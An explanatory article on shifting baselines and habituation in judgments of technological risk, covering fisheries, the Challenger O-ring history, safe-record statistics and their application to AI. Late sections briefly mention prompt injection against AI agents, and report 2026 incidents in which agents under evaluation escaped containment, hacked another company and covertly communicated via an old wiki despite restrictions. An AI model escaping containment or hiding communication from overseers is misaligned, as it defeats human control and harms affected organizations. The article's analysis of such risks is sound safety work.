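# Shifting baselines and habituation in human judgments of technological risk

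## How a moving standard of comparison changes a judgment of risk

People judge how dangerous something is partly by comparing it with what they are used to, and that standard changes over time. Psychologists, ecologists and safety engineers have each studied what happens when the standard shifts along with the risk being judged. This matters for artificial intelligence, where abilities and risks change in many small steps, but the mechanism is general, and a gas network can illustrate it.

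Suppose a network had 100 serious leaks in every recorded year through 2000, and the number has risen by two every year since. In 2020 there are 140. An auditor who compares each year with 2000 reports 40 extra leaks, a rise of 40%. The network's manager compares each year with the average of the previous five, which is 134, and reports six extra leaks. In 2040 the network has 180 leaks. The auditor correctly reports 80 extra, and the manager, also correctly, reports six again.

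The auditor and the manager each compare against a baseline, the state of affairs a person or institution uses to judge how bad or unusual something is. The auditor uses a fixed reference point, a dated or numerical standard that does not move with recent experience. The manager uses a rolling reference, which is recalculated from recent conditions at regular intervals. Most people do no such calculation, but their sense of what is normal may move in much the same way. A shifting baseline is any baseline that moves toward recent conditions, so that slow change goes unnoticed or looks small.

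None of this shows what the manager will tolerate. Suppose the company decided in 2000 to replace the pipes if leaks passed 110, but in 2020 it tolerates 140. If the only change is that people have grown used to the higher number, this is drift in tolerated risk, a rise over time in the level of accepted risk that occurs without new evidence or argument to justify it. If engineers have meanwhile shown that leaks of this kind almost never ignite, the company may be tolerating more leaks without tolerating more risk.

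### Noticing, feeling, estimating and accepting

"Getting used to it" can mean at least four different changes. Someone who has worked on the network for twenty years may notice less, and miss that this winter was worse than the last. They may feel less, so that a leak report that would once have spoiled their evening no longer does. They may estimate a lower probability, putting the chance of a fatal explosion next year at 1 in 1,000 when they once said 1 in 100. Or they may accept more risk, so that their estimate stays the same but they agree to carry on at a level they would once have refused.

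Noticing a risk, feeling worried about it, estimating its odds and accepting it can each change while the others stay the same. A surgeon's pulse may stop racing before an operation even though the surgeon's estimate of the death rate has not changed and matches the hospital's records. A regulator may raise a legal limit because the benefits have grown, while still paying full attention to the danger and estimating it the same as before. The four also need different measurements. Researchers can measure noticing with a detection test, feeling with a pulse reading or a rating of worry, estimates by asking people for the odds, and acceptance by observing what people permit when shown the odds. A survey that finds people less worried than they were five years ago has measured their feeling, but not what odds they would give or what limit they would set.

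In psychology, habituation is a weakening response to a stimulus that is repeated without consequence, and sensitization is a strengthening response to a repeated stimulus. In either case, the new response may fit the facts better or worse than the old one. Both differ from drift in tolerated risk, which is a change in what people accept. Showing that people now accept too much risk therefore takes more than evidence that they react less strongly to it, but writers on the subject often omit the further evidence.

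### Adaptation level and the just-noticeable difference

The American psychologist Harry Helson developed the classic theory of a moving standard in the mid-twentieth century. In his adaptation-level theory, people judge a stimulus as large or small relative to an adaptation level, which is roughly a running average of what they have experienced. *Sensation weighting in duration discrimination* (Hellström, Patching and Rammsayer, 2020) describes this level as a weighted geometric mean of past stimuli, with weights that depend on how recent each one is. A simplified version, which *Being paid relatively well most of the time* applies to satisfaction with wages, sets the judgment equal to k × (stimulus − average), where k only adjusts the result to the scale in use. The same stimulus can therefore seem large to one person and small to another with a different history.

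An experiment with lifted weights shows the standard of comparison shifting twice within one sitting. In *bayes4psy*, Demšar, Repovš and Štrumbelj (2020) analyse this experiment, in which blindfolded participants rated film canisters, identical in size and shape, on a nine-step scale from "very very light" to "very very heavy". One group began with ten rounds of light canisters (45 to 85 grams) and another with ten rounds of heavy ones (145 to 185 grams). The experimenter then switched both groups to the same medium set (95 to 135 grams) without pausing or telling them. At the switch, the model's estimated ratings were about 8 for the group that had lifted light canisters and about 6 for the group that had lifted heavy ones. The ratings converged over the following rounds. The experiment does not show whether the canisters felt different or whether participants had merely adjusted their use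 of the word "heavy" to the current set.

Standards also shift outside the laboratory, over months. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed language models and vote for the better one, for a tie, or for "both are bad". They analyzed 1,260,967 votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed. "Both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% of the total, and for the same pair their share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 2024, when the data were densest, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat. People kept ranking the two answers as before but became harder to satisfy with either.

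Under Chen and colleagues' rule, a voter rejects both answers when the better one falls below the voter's threshold. Rejections can therefore rise because voters notice more flaws in the same answer or because their thresholds have risen, and the study's headline measure of pickiness combines the two. Voters were no harsher after a comparison that included a strong model, so the standard seems to shift slowly. People who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote, which suggests that they had picked up the standard elsewhere. The study concerns the quality of answers, not danger, and the standard grew stricter because the surrounding products were improving. Where a hazard is getting worse, the same mechanism would make the standard laxer.

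Adaptation level sets the zero point of a judgment. The just-noticeable difference, or difference limen, is how far from that point a stimulus must lie before people detect it. To measure it, experimenters commonly present a standard and a comparison one after the other. They find the value that people call greater than the standard on 75% of trials and the value they call smaller on 75%, and take half the distance between the two. The nineteenth-century German physiologist Ernst Heinrich Weber found that, over a wide range, the just-noticeable difference is a constant fraction of the starting level. For carried weight the fraction is roughly 10%, according to *Weighing heavy*, a study of heavy serving dishes. A person holding one kilogram can therefore detect an extra 100 grams or so, while a person holding ten kilograms needs about one more kilogram to notice a change.

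Applying Weber's fraction to risk requires care because people don't perceive leak rates directly. A manager who reads "140" beside "134" sees the difference at once. The fraction is a better guide to people who judge by impression, as most people do with most technologies.

### How far a trailing reference falls behind

The manager's five-year average is one way for a reference to move. Another needs no record of past years, only the current reference and the latest observation:

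r(t+1) = r(t) + a(x(t) − r(t))

Here x(t) is the hazard in year t, r(t) is the reference, and a is the fraction of the gap between them, from 0 to 1, that the reference closes each year. The reference never moves if a is 0, and equals last year's hazard if a is 1. Forecasters call this rule exponential smoothing. *Forecasting with Single Exponential Smoothing*, a page in the handbook of NIST, the US standards agency, explains it as the old forecast plus an adjustment for the last error. Hellström and colleagues set out the same rule as a model of perception, in which people compare each new stimulus with an "internal reference" that they keep updating.

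Now let the hazard rise by b every year, and write d(t) for the gap x(t) − r(t). From one year to the next the hazard goes up by b and the reference goes up by a·d(t), so

d(t+1) = d(t) + b − a·d(t)

While the gap d is small, the hazard rises faster than the reference, so the gap widens. A wider gap makes the reference rise faster, so the gap levels off at b/a, where a·d = b. If the gap starts at zero, it is d(t) = (b/a)(1 − (1 − a)^t) after t years. For the gas network b is 2, and if a is 0.2 the gap is 2 leaks after one year, 3.6 after two, and never more than 10.

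A plain average of the last w years behaves much the same. Those years are 1 to w years old, so their average age is (w+1)/2, which *Forecasting with moving averages* (Nau, 2014) gives as the lag. The gap is the amount the hazard rises over that time, b(w+1)/2. For five years, the gap is 2 × 3 = 6, the manager's figure. The two formulas agree when a = 2/(w+1), so for a steady trend, closing a fifth of the gap each year is equivalent to averaging the last nine years.

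| Years after 2000 | Leaks | Gap from the year 2000 | Gap from the last five years' average | Gap from an updated reference (a = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 110 | 10 | 6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 120 | 20 | 6 | 8.9 |
| 20 | 140 | 40 | 6 | 9.9 |
| 40 | 180 | 80 | 6 | 10.0 |

The gap from the fixed year is b times the number of years elapsed, so it grows for as long as the hazard does. Noisy data follow the same pattern roughly. In a sample series from NIST, the data rise from 6.4 to 22.4 over ten periods, or about 1.8 per period, and the reference updates with a = 0.3. The formula gives a lag of about 6, while the last four gaps range from 3.7 to 8.9.

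Weber's fraction makes a rise in leaks even harder to notice for someone whose reference moves. Suppose, for illustration, that people notice an excess of leaks only when it passes 10% of their reference. Measured against the number of leaks in 2000, the excess reaches 10% in the fifth year. Measured against the updated reference, it peaks at about 8% around the twelfth year and then shrinks, because the gap stops growing while the reference keeps rising. A person using the updated reference therefore never notices the increase. Had leaks risen by four a year instead of two, the excess over the updated reference would have passed 10% in the fourth year.

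So a moving reference conceals change only when the change is slow compared with the speed of updating. The ceiling of b/a also applies only if the hazard rises by equal amounts. If the hazard instead grows by a constant percentage p, the gap keeps widening in absolute terms but settles at p/a as a share of the reference. With growth of 3% a year and a = 0.2, the hazard settles at 15% above the reference and stays there. The value of a for real people has to be measured, and studies of unusual weather offer some of the little direct evidence.

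Letting a reference move can improve forecasts. Nau tries several forecasts on a series that wanders up and down with hardly any lasting trend, and those that lightly smoothed recent values did best. The average of the last five values had a typical error of about 102, compared with 121 for the average of the whole series and 122 for the latest value alone. A steady trend makes such averages less accurate, and Nau's remedy is to add a constant for the trend. A manager who did so would expect 140 leaks in 2020, count 140, and not be surprised, but the pipes would leak just as much. A reference can be used to predict a hazard or to decide how much of it is acceptable, and a reference that suits one purpose may not suit the other.

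### The frog, and three views about people

Popular writing illustrates this with the story of a frog that jumps out of hot water but stays in water that warms slowly, and dies. Zoologists reject the story. Victor Hutchison of the University of Oklahoma, who spent years measuring amphibians' heat tolerance, told Reuters that a slowly heated animal will always try to escape at some point, according to The Philippine Star's *Are People Like Frogs?* (2007). Guevara-Molina, Gomes and Camacho (2020), in *Effects of dehydration on thermoregulatory behavior and thermal tolerance limits*, warmed young bullfrogs in a dry metal container with a half-open lid. All 15 fully hydrated frogs left, at an average body temperature of 35.9 °C, and slower heating did not detectably change the temperature at which they left. Eight of the 15 most dehydrated frogs stayed and died. A German experiment of 1875 did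 report that frogs stayed in water heated more slowly than in any of the bullfrog trials, so the legend had some basis. The story is still a figure of speech, and claims about people need evidence from studies of people.

There are three views of how people respond to continued exposure to a risk. One is that their tolerance gradually rises as the hazard grows. *Shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2018) argues this for the natural world, where each generation takes the degraded environment it grew up in as normal. Another view is that growing used to a risk is often sound learning, because repeated exposure without harm is evidence that the danger is smaller than people feared. The third is that exposure can also raise alarm, so that people who see more of a hazard come to tolerate less of it.

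## The case that tolerance of risk drifts upward

The best-known account of upward drift comes from fisheries. In a one-page essay in 1995, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly argued that fishers and marine scientists treat the stocks they saw at the start of their careers as natural, and measure later losses from there. The next generation starts with smaller stocks and treats those as natural. Pauly called this the shifting baseline syndrome. Others had noticed the pattern long before. In 1903 H. C. Dannevig, an Australian fisheries official, looked at fishers' answers about whether the supply of Murray cod was falling. *The shifting baseline syndrome as a connective concept* (Alleway, Klein and colleagues, 2023) reports that opinion changed evenly "from the younger to the older".

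If a fish stock halves every 30 years and a fisher's career lasts 30 years, every fisher sees half the fish disappear. After three successive careers, an eighth of the original stock remains, but the third fisher, who started with a quarter of it, reports a loss of only half. The shared standard falls because new fishers replace old ones, even though no one forgets anything or relaxes their own standards.

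In 2009 the conservation scientist Sarah Papworth and colleagues distinguished this process, generational amnesia, from personal amnesia (Jones, 2021, *The role of shifting baseline syndrome in conservation*). In generational amnesia, knowledge is lost because younger people never saw the earlier conditions and older people do not pass on what they saw. In personal amnesia, people forget their own earlier experience and come to believe that things were always as they are now. The updating reference in the gas-network example resembles personal amnesia. Generational amnesia requires turnover, but it could still matter for a technology that changes within months because staff and users turn over much faster than human generations. Someone who first used an AI system in 2026 has no memory of what worried people about the systems of 2022.

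Soga and Gaston add that the syndrome can reinforce itself. Its first result, they write, is "increased tolerance for progressive environmental degradation". People who tolerate the present state have less reason to prevent further decline, and that decline lowers the next generation's starting point. People's idea of a healthy environment also changes, so they may resist efforts to restore it. In Arizona, where a century without fires had made the pine forests unusually dense, people living near the forests were less likely to support thinning them. Officials who set targets from recent data may also meet them and relax. On the Dogger Bank in the North Sea, where human activity began before the sixteenth century, planners based conservation targets only on present-day data.

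If these loops work as described, drift has no obvious stopping point. But Soga and Gaston offer them as a conceptual framework, and each example illustrates only one link in a loop. The Arizona residents may have disliked the smoke and danger of deliberate burning regardless of what they thought a forest should look like.

The same process can run in the opposite direction, which conservationists call "lifting baselines". Jones describes a part of rural Scotland where local people passionately opposed turning moorland back into woodland, but a generation later local people prevented the trees from being harvested.

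### What the field studies measure

Much of the evidence comes from surveys that compare age groups. In 2005 Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues reported on 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California, where fish populations had fallen steeply over 60 years. Old fishers named five times as many depleted species and four times as many depleted fishing sites as young fishers did. On their best day ever, old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper as young fishers had on theirs. Few of the young fishers realized that large fish had ever been common.

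Surveys like this measure what people know about the past, while *Documenting Loss of Large Trophy Fish from the Florida Keys* (McClenachan, 2009) comes closer to measuring what they accept. Passengers returning from day trips out of Key West pose at the dock beside a board hung with the day's largest fish, and McClenachan measured 1,275 fish in photographs taken between 1956 and 2007. Their average weight fell from 19.9 kg to 2.3 kg, mostly because small snappers had replaced large groupers and sharks. Bans on catching some of the biggest species account for part of the change, but average size fell even when the protected species were excluded. Over the same period, the price of a trip stayed between $40 and $48 a day, in 2007 dollars. The number of passengers per trip did not change significantly between 1982 and 2006.

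McClenachan concludes that the fishing community's baseline had shifted, because customers paid the same for a catch that weighed 88% less. The prices and passenger numbers are also consistent with other explanations. McClenachan did not ask passengers what they expected to catch. Many may have mainly wanted a day at sea, and might have paid as much in 1956 for a catch of small snappers.

In *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation*, Jones, Turvey and colleagues (2020) questioned 330 people online about ten British bird species and compared the answers with long-term bird counts. Older people's picture of the past matched the counts significantly better than younger people's. For three declining species, older people were also more likely to see a greater need for conservation. This is some of the little evidence linking lost memory to a laxer judgment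 about what to do. Jones and colleagues write that "there is little empirical evidence" for the syndrome, despite its growing recognition. Alleway and colleagues likewise find a lack of evidence on why baselines shift systematically and why the shifts go unnoticed, although by their count other publications had cited Pauly's single page 1,560 times by March 2023.

The evidence is thin partly because age groups can differ for several reasons. Older people may know more because they have spent more hours on the water, or they may feel that everything used to be better. In a single survey, everyone aged 70 also belongs to the same generation, so the effects of age and generation are hard to separate.

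To distinguish amnesia from a difference in age, researchers need an independent record of the same species, place and period to check each person's memory against. They also need to measure experience separately from age. Jones argues that the Gulf of California survey does not confirm the syndrome by this standard, because it uses age as a proxy for experience. A 2020 study of coral reef scientists in Florida measured experience in hours of diving, but relied on the scientists' own accounts of how the reefs had changed. Papworth and colleagues met the standard in a Yorkshire village. Older, more experienced residents were best at naming the three garden birds that had been most common in the past. Residents who believed that nothing had changed tended to name the birds that are common now, as personal amnesia predicts.

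Two additions would improve the test. Researchers could include species that have become more common, because people with good memories should notice increases as well as declines, while nostalgic people should report declines in every species. They could also repeat the survey decades later and compare the 30-year-olds of each period. To measure drift in tolerated risk, they would have to ask both groups how much loss they would accept.

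A careful study by Jones, Turvey and Papworth (2021), *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome in environmental managers?*, found almost no sign of the effect in interviews with 44 professionals and volunteers who monitor birds or set targets for them in England. Experience had no significant effect on their views of the current, maximum or target numbers of any of six species. The differences were so small that they would hardly matter in practice even if a larger sample confirmed them. This result fits poorly with Pauly's argument, which was about professionals. It may be because people who monitor birds work from written counts. If so, drift would mainly threaten judgments made from memory.

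### How O-ring erosion became acceptable at NASA

NASA kept written records, but they did not prevent the loss of the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The failure began at a joint in one of the booster rockets, where rubber seals called O-rings were supposed to hold back hot gas. Engineers had known for years that the gas was eroding the seals. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, NASA and its contractor were slow to see that the joint was faulty, failed to fix it, and eventually came to regard the flaw as "an acceptable flight risk".

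The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how this happened and named the process normalization of deviance, in which an organization comes to treat departures from its own safety standard as normal. In *System Effects*, she describes how the evidence looked to engineers at the time. After a flight with erosion, the next would come back with less damage or none, which persuaded them that they had fixed the problem. Sometimes the damage exceeded what they had learned to accept, but the circumstances seemed so unusual that they did not expect a repeat. Once erosion became frequent, they took its regularity as a sign that the joint was behaving as predicted.

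Engineers tried to solve the problem of erosion in the shuttle's O-rings. They added heat-resistant putty as a further sealant, and the repairs seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. A second O-ring behind the first also held each time. NASA then waived its requirements for the seals, which made it acceptable to fly with a little erosion. Vaughan says in Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy* that the people responsible "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk".

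Engineers therefore came to treat a successful flight as evidence of safety in several steps. When a seal eroded and the shuttle still returned, it showed that the shuttle could survive that much erosion at least once. Engineers analyzed the damage, decided they understood it, and widened the range they considered acceptable. Similar damage on a later flight then fell within that range and caused no alarm, and worse damage could be only slightly over the new limit. But the commission found that neither NASA nor the contractor understood why the erosion was happening.

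A run of successes is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss before the Challenger accident. If the chance of disaster had been 1 in 100 on every flight, the probability of 24 safe flights would have been about 79%. If the chance had been 1 in 25, the probability would still have been about 38%, so NASA could not tell from the record alone which risk it faced.

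The night before the launch, with below-freezing temperatures forecast, engineers at the contractor, Morton Thiokol, argued against flying. The company initially advised in writing against any launch below 53°F (12°C), but the engineers did not have enough data to convince NASA's managers that the flight was unsafe. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) interprets this as a reversal of the burden of proof. NASA had once required people to establish that a flight was safe, but now it required those who urged caution to prove that it was unsafe. This change matters most when data are scarce, because ignorance about how the seals behaved in the cold would once have been a reason to wait but now allowed the launch.

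Investigators disagree about what the decision-makers knew. The Presidential Commission concluded that those who approved the launch were unaware of the recent history of O-ring problems, which would make the accident partly a failure to pass on information. Vaughan writes that everyone at the agency knew the history and that the question was how they defined the risk. Part of the answer may be what Vaughan calls structural secrecy. Senior reviewers depended on analysis from project teams that had already judged the erosion safe, so a reviewer could know that the seals eroded without learning how serious the erosion was.

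Vaughan's account also limits what the case can show about tolerance. NASA did stop flights for problems that looked like clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine, so it had not become more willing to accept danger in general. "No one was playing 'Russian roulette'", Vaughan writes in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. The engineers' estimate of the danger had fallen, and they would have denied accepting more of it. The case still counts as drift in tolerated risk, because NASA allowed more and more departure from its own standard, which its new analyses did not justify. Vaughan finds the same pattern behind the loss of the shuttle *Columbia* 17 years later.

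### The argument applied to AI

In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI agents, programs in which a language model takes actions such as sending email or running code. Language models do not follow instructions consistently, and an attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, hiding commands in a web page or document that the model will read. Rehberger argues that companies still let agents take consequential actions, and that as most of these go well, they relax or drop human supervision because "it worked last time". *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison 2025) quotes his claim that organizations "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security". The commission on *Challenger* had used nearly the same words about NASA, saying that people there took growing risks apparently "because they got away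 with it the last time".

A record without incidents is even less informative when the danger comes from an attacker. Attackers put in more effort as the rewards grow, whereas an O-ring does not become more likely to fail because more depends on it. If companies give agents access to more money and data, an attack that was not worth attempting last year may be worth attempting now. But less supervision is reasonable if the agents have become reliable enough to need less. To show that tolerance of risk has drifted upward, we would need evidence that supervision fell faster than reliability rose.

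Barkett and colleagues argue more broadly that AI companies are structurally predisposed to drift toward failure, even when everyone in them means well and follows the rules. They draw on *Challenger*, the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, in which flight-control software repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. They identify four mechanisms in these disasters and believe all four are at work in AI development.

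| Mechanism | Example from the disasters | Counterpart in AI, according to Barkett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | NASA's launch schedule had already slipped several times | Laboratories compete with each other, and the United States competes with China |
| False assurance from prior success | Each shuttle that returned made the next approval easier | Developers treat good test scores and uneventful releases as evidence of safety |
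| Structural secrecy | Reactor operators handled anomalies informally, without systematic reports | Safety researchers' concerns may not reach the people who decide on releases |
| Erosion of independent oversight | Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis that the US aviation regulator nominally oversaw | Companies write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies |

The evidence for competition and self-policing is largely public. The evidence for structural secrecy is weaker because it rests mainly on what departing safety researchers have said. Even if all four mechanisms are present, they are only conditions in which standards might slip. Showing that standards have slipped requires an earlier standard for comparison. NASA had written requirements for its seals, but Barkett and colleagues observe that AI has no mature standard, so industry practice becomes the baseline.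 They still describe the burden of proof as having shifted just as it did at NASA. If AI developers never had to prove a system safe before releasing it, that burden has not shifted, and their situation is closer to that of Pauly's young fishers, who take the conditions they find as normal. The safety policies that AI companies have since published do provide something to measure against.

Barkett and colleagues also argue that AI is in a worse position because mechanisms that appeared singly in the earlier disasters now appear together. Their own cases don't support this. Production pressure and false assurance were both present before *Challenger*, and Vaughan adds structural secrecy. Boeing faced both commercial pressure from Airbus and weak oversight. A better reason for concern is that nobody can yet inspect a language model the way engineers can inspect an O-ring and measure its erosion.

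A deeper problem is that Barkett and colleagues picked the three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, which happened because they were disasters. If 900 of 1,000 organizations had let their standards slip, and disaster struck 1 in 100 of both groups, nine of the ten disasters would occur in organizations that had drifted. An investigator who studied only those ten would find drift in almost all of them, even though it had caused none. Barkett and colleagues concede that their cases cannot show how often the dynamics of drift "end in failure". Such cases also cannot establish that drift raises the odds of disaster at all. For that, someone would have to compare organizations that drifted with similar ones that did not, including those where nothing went wrong.

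A 2023 review that Barkett and colleagues cite covered 33 studies in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail, and found signs of normalization in every sector. This suggests that such drift is common. If so, most episodes must end without a major disaster, since those are rare. Drift would still be dangerous where a single disaster could be irreversible, which is what Barkett and colleagues fear from AI. They also point to an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped containment and compromised another organization's working systems. The incident shows that containment can fail, but it is evidence of drift only if OpenAI had loosened its precautions beforehand.

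Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that the signs of normalized deviance they cite, including resignations by safety researchers and repeated revisions of safety policies, would also appear if companies were learning under difficult conditions. To distinguish the two, they propose coding each revision of a company's policy as stricter or more permissive and comparing its timing with outside events. Revisions that follow new safety information would suggest learning, while revisions that follow competitors' moves and use increasingly permissive language would suggest that deviance is becoming normal. The test will be hard to apply when a rival's release and a new safety finding arrive in the same month. A more permissive rule can also be the right response to evidence that a danger is smaller than previously thought.

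## The case that growing used to a risk is often sound learning

Someone who rides an elevator four times a day, 250 days a year, has taken 20,000 rides after 20 years. If they were nervous on the first ride and calm on the last, few people would say their standards had slipped. They began with only a guess about how dangerous elevators are and have since gathered evidence. If their fear had never faded, they might have switched to the stairs, where people also get hurt.

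First guesses about the risk of any new technology rest on little data, so many will be badly wrong, and people who guessed too high will become calmer as they learn. Their calm is sound if the evidence justifies their new estimate, and statisticians can calculate how far a safe record supports that estimate.

### How much a safe record proves

Suppose each use of a technology either fails or does not, and nobody knows the chance of failure, p. One can start with a uniform prior, which treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, interpret this prior as equivalent to having already seen two trials, one of which failed. After n more trials without a failure, the tally is one failure in n + 2 trials, so the estimated chance that the next trial fails is 1/(n + 2).

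The true p could well be higher than this estimate. The chance of n safe trials in a row is (1 − p)^n, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. Statisticians therefore use the "rule of three", which says that after n trials with no failures, they can be 95% confident that p is at most about 3/n. The uniform prior gives nearly the same limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/(n+1)). Under that prior, the chance that the next n trials will all be safe is (n + 1)/(2n + 1).

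| Safe trials so far (n) | Estimated chance that the next one fails | 95% upper bound, uniform prior | Rule of three (3/n) | Chance that the next n are all safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.3% | 23.8% | 30% | 52% |
| 100 | 0.98% | 2.9% | 3% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.30% | 0.3% | 50% |

After a thousand safe trials, the next one looks very safe, but the chance of getting through another thousand without an accident is only even. A safe record is therefore much better evidence for continuing a little longer than for a large expansion. The elevator rider's 20,000 safe rides put the upper bound on the risk at about 1 in 6,700 per ride, which would still allow three accidents in the next 20,000. The rider's calm is justified mostly by the record of millions of other riders. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a statistical reminder for surgeons, likewise warns against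 assuming that a technique is safe because nothing has gone wrong yet.

A uniform prior is also a poor description of what most people believe, since it gives even odds that the technology fails more than half the time. Winkler and colleagues show how much the choice of prior matters, using the example of a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give patients before a scan. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients, and the first 167 patients to receive the new one have had no such reaction. By the rule of three, the new agent's rate could be as high as 1.8%, twelve times the old rate. But suppose doctors expected the new agent to resemble the old one, and were 95% sure that its rate was below 0.75%. After the same 167 patients, their estimate falls to 0.022%, with an upper bound of 0.11%, so the new agent already looks safer than the old one.

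More safe trials do not settle such a disagreement. Another standard prior, also meant to express ignorance, gives an estimate about half as large as the uniform prior does. The ratio is still about one half after a million safe trials, and only failures bring it closer to one.

Keeping an estimate high is not always cautious, either. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening program for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Under the best estimate of the test's false-positive rate, the chance that she had the disorder was 5.3%. If doctors used the higher rate given by the rule-of-three limit, that chance fell to 1.8%, which made the danger to her look smaller.

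### What people accepted in 1978 and in 2013

The American engineer Chauncey Starr made learning from experience the basis of a theory of acceptable risk. In *Social benefit versus technological risk* (1969), Starr argued that societies reach an acceptable balance between a technology's benefits and its cost in lives "by trial, error and subsequent corrective steps". The death rates that people put up with should then reveal what they find acceptable. Starr compared deaths per person per hour of exposure with the average annual benefit per person. The public, Starr concluded, accepts risks about 1,000 times higher when they are voluntary, according to Quest Consultants' *Risk Acceptance Criteria or "How Safe is Safe Enough?"*

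Starr's method cannot detect drift, because it treats whatever people currently tolerate as their considered preference. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues instead asked 76 people from the League of Women Voters in Oregon to judge 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power. Two qualities accounted for most of the differences in how people perceived the risks. One was dread, which was high for risks that seemed catastrophic and fatal. The other was how unknown a risk was, which was high for risks that were new, delayed or poorly understood. In half of all the judgments, people said the activity should be safer.

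Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013. Participants ranked the 30 risks in almost the same order as before (a correlation of 0.83, where 1 would mean identical rankings), and dread and unfamiliarity still explained most of the pattern. But the share of "should be safer" judgments had fallen from 50% to 26%, and the share that called the present risk acceptable had risen from 40% to 66%.

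Much of this change in judgment could be learning. People dreaded commercial aviation less than before, and deaths in air accidents had fallen since the 1970s even as passenger numbers grew. Spray cans seemed less mysterious after an international agreement restricted the ozone-damaging chemicals in them. Judgments of high-school and college football moved the other way as people heard more about concussions. Judgments of vaccines moved against the evidence, since people dreaded them more and thought them less well understood even though they had become safer and more effective.

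Some of the answers are harder to explain as learning. In 1978, the riskier people thought an activity was, the more they wanted its risk reduced. By 2013 that link had almost disappeared. People rated handguns the riskiest of the 30 items, yet on average they wanted the risk left roughly where it was. American firearm deaths had fallen from 16 per 100,000 people in 1975 to 10.4 in 2011, which may partly explain this. The average could also hide a split between people who wanted much less risk and people who would have allowed more.

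Fox-Glassman and Weber think the greater acceptance probably reflects both a real fall in many of the risks and growing familiarity with them, but their data cannot separate the two. Participants gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the others relative to it, so the scores would not have shown a fall in the perceived danger of all 30 items. The Oregon group was also liberal and environmentally minded, and may already have set stricter standards than most Americans did in 1978.

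### Whether AI meets the conditions

The rule of three works only if the trials are independent, have two possible outcomes and all have the same chance of failure, according to O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook. To act on the result, one also needs to know that people notice failures and that a single failure can do only limited harm.

AI developers keep releasing models that differ from the previous ones, and even an old model poses a different risk once someone gives it access to a bank account. Experience with one model is still evidence about the next, but how much is a matter of judgment. Someone who thinks 1,000 safe uses of the old model count as much as 100 of the new one should put the upper bound on the new model's risk at 3%, not 0.3%.

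A model's uses are also not independent. Every copy shares the same weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, so a flaw in one copy is a flaw in all of them. If an attacker finds a prompt that defeats the model's safeguards, it may work everywhere on the same day. A million conversations without incident are good evidence about random mistakes in ordinary use, but poor evidence about a flaw that needs an unusual trigger, because the trigger may not have appeared in any of them.

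Unnoticed failures weaken the record further. If people detect only a tenth of failures, the upper bound on the true rate is 30/n instead of 3/n. In 2026, after AI agents that OpenAI was testing had hacked the AI company Hugging Face, details emerged of other episodes in tests that people might have wrongly counted as uneventful. In one, agents had used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions.

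The size of the harm matters because the 3/n bound applies only to how often failures happen. A company can learn from a chatbot's arithmetic errors, correct them and carry on. Starr's trial and error works only if society survives its errors, and no practical number of safe trials makes a risk acceptable if one failure could be irreversible.

Everyday mistakes, such as faulty code or invented citations, come closest to meeting all of these conditions. They are common, usually visible and mostly limited in their effects, so people who have relaxed about them may simply have learned how often they happen. They have learned much less about whether a future model could help someone build a weapon, because a short record is likely to miss a rare disaster.

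### "AI as Normal Technology" and its revisions

AI's own record is short, so judgments of its risk depend heavily on which earlier technologies people compare it with. The best-known case for comparing it with ordinary technologies is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They see AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the word does not mean minor or harmless. They expect AI's largest economic and social effects to take decades, because businesses and institutions adopt new methods slowly. In statistical terms, they propose an informed prior, much as Winkler and colleagues did when they started from the old contrast agent.

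In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) restated the core argument that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it, so institutions have many chances to intervene. They noted that widely predicted election manipulation had not materialized, but that the harm flattering chatbots did to some users had surprised most observers. They therefore favored resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, over trying to predict and prevent every danger.

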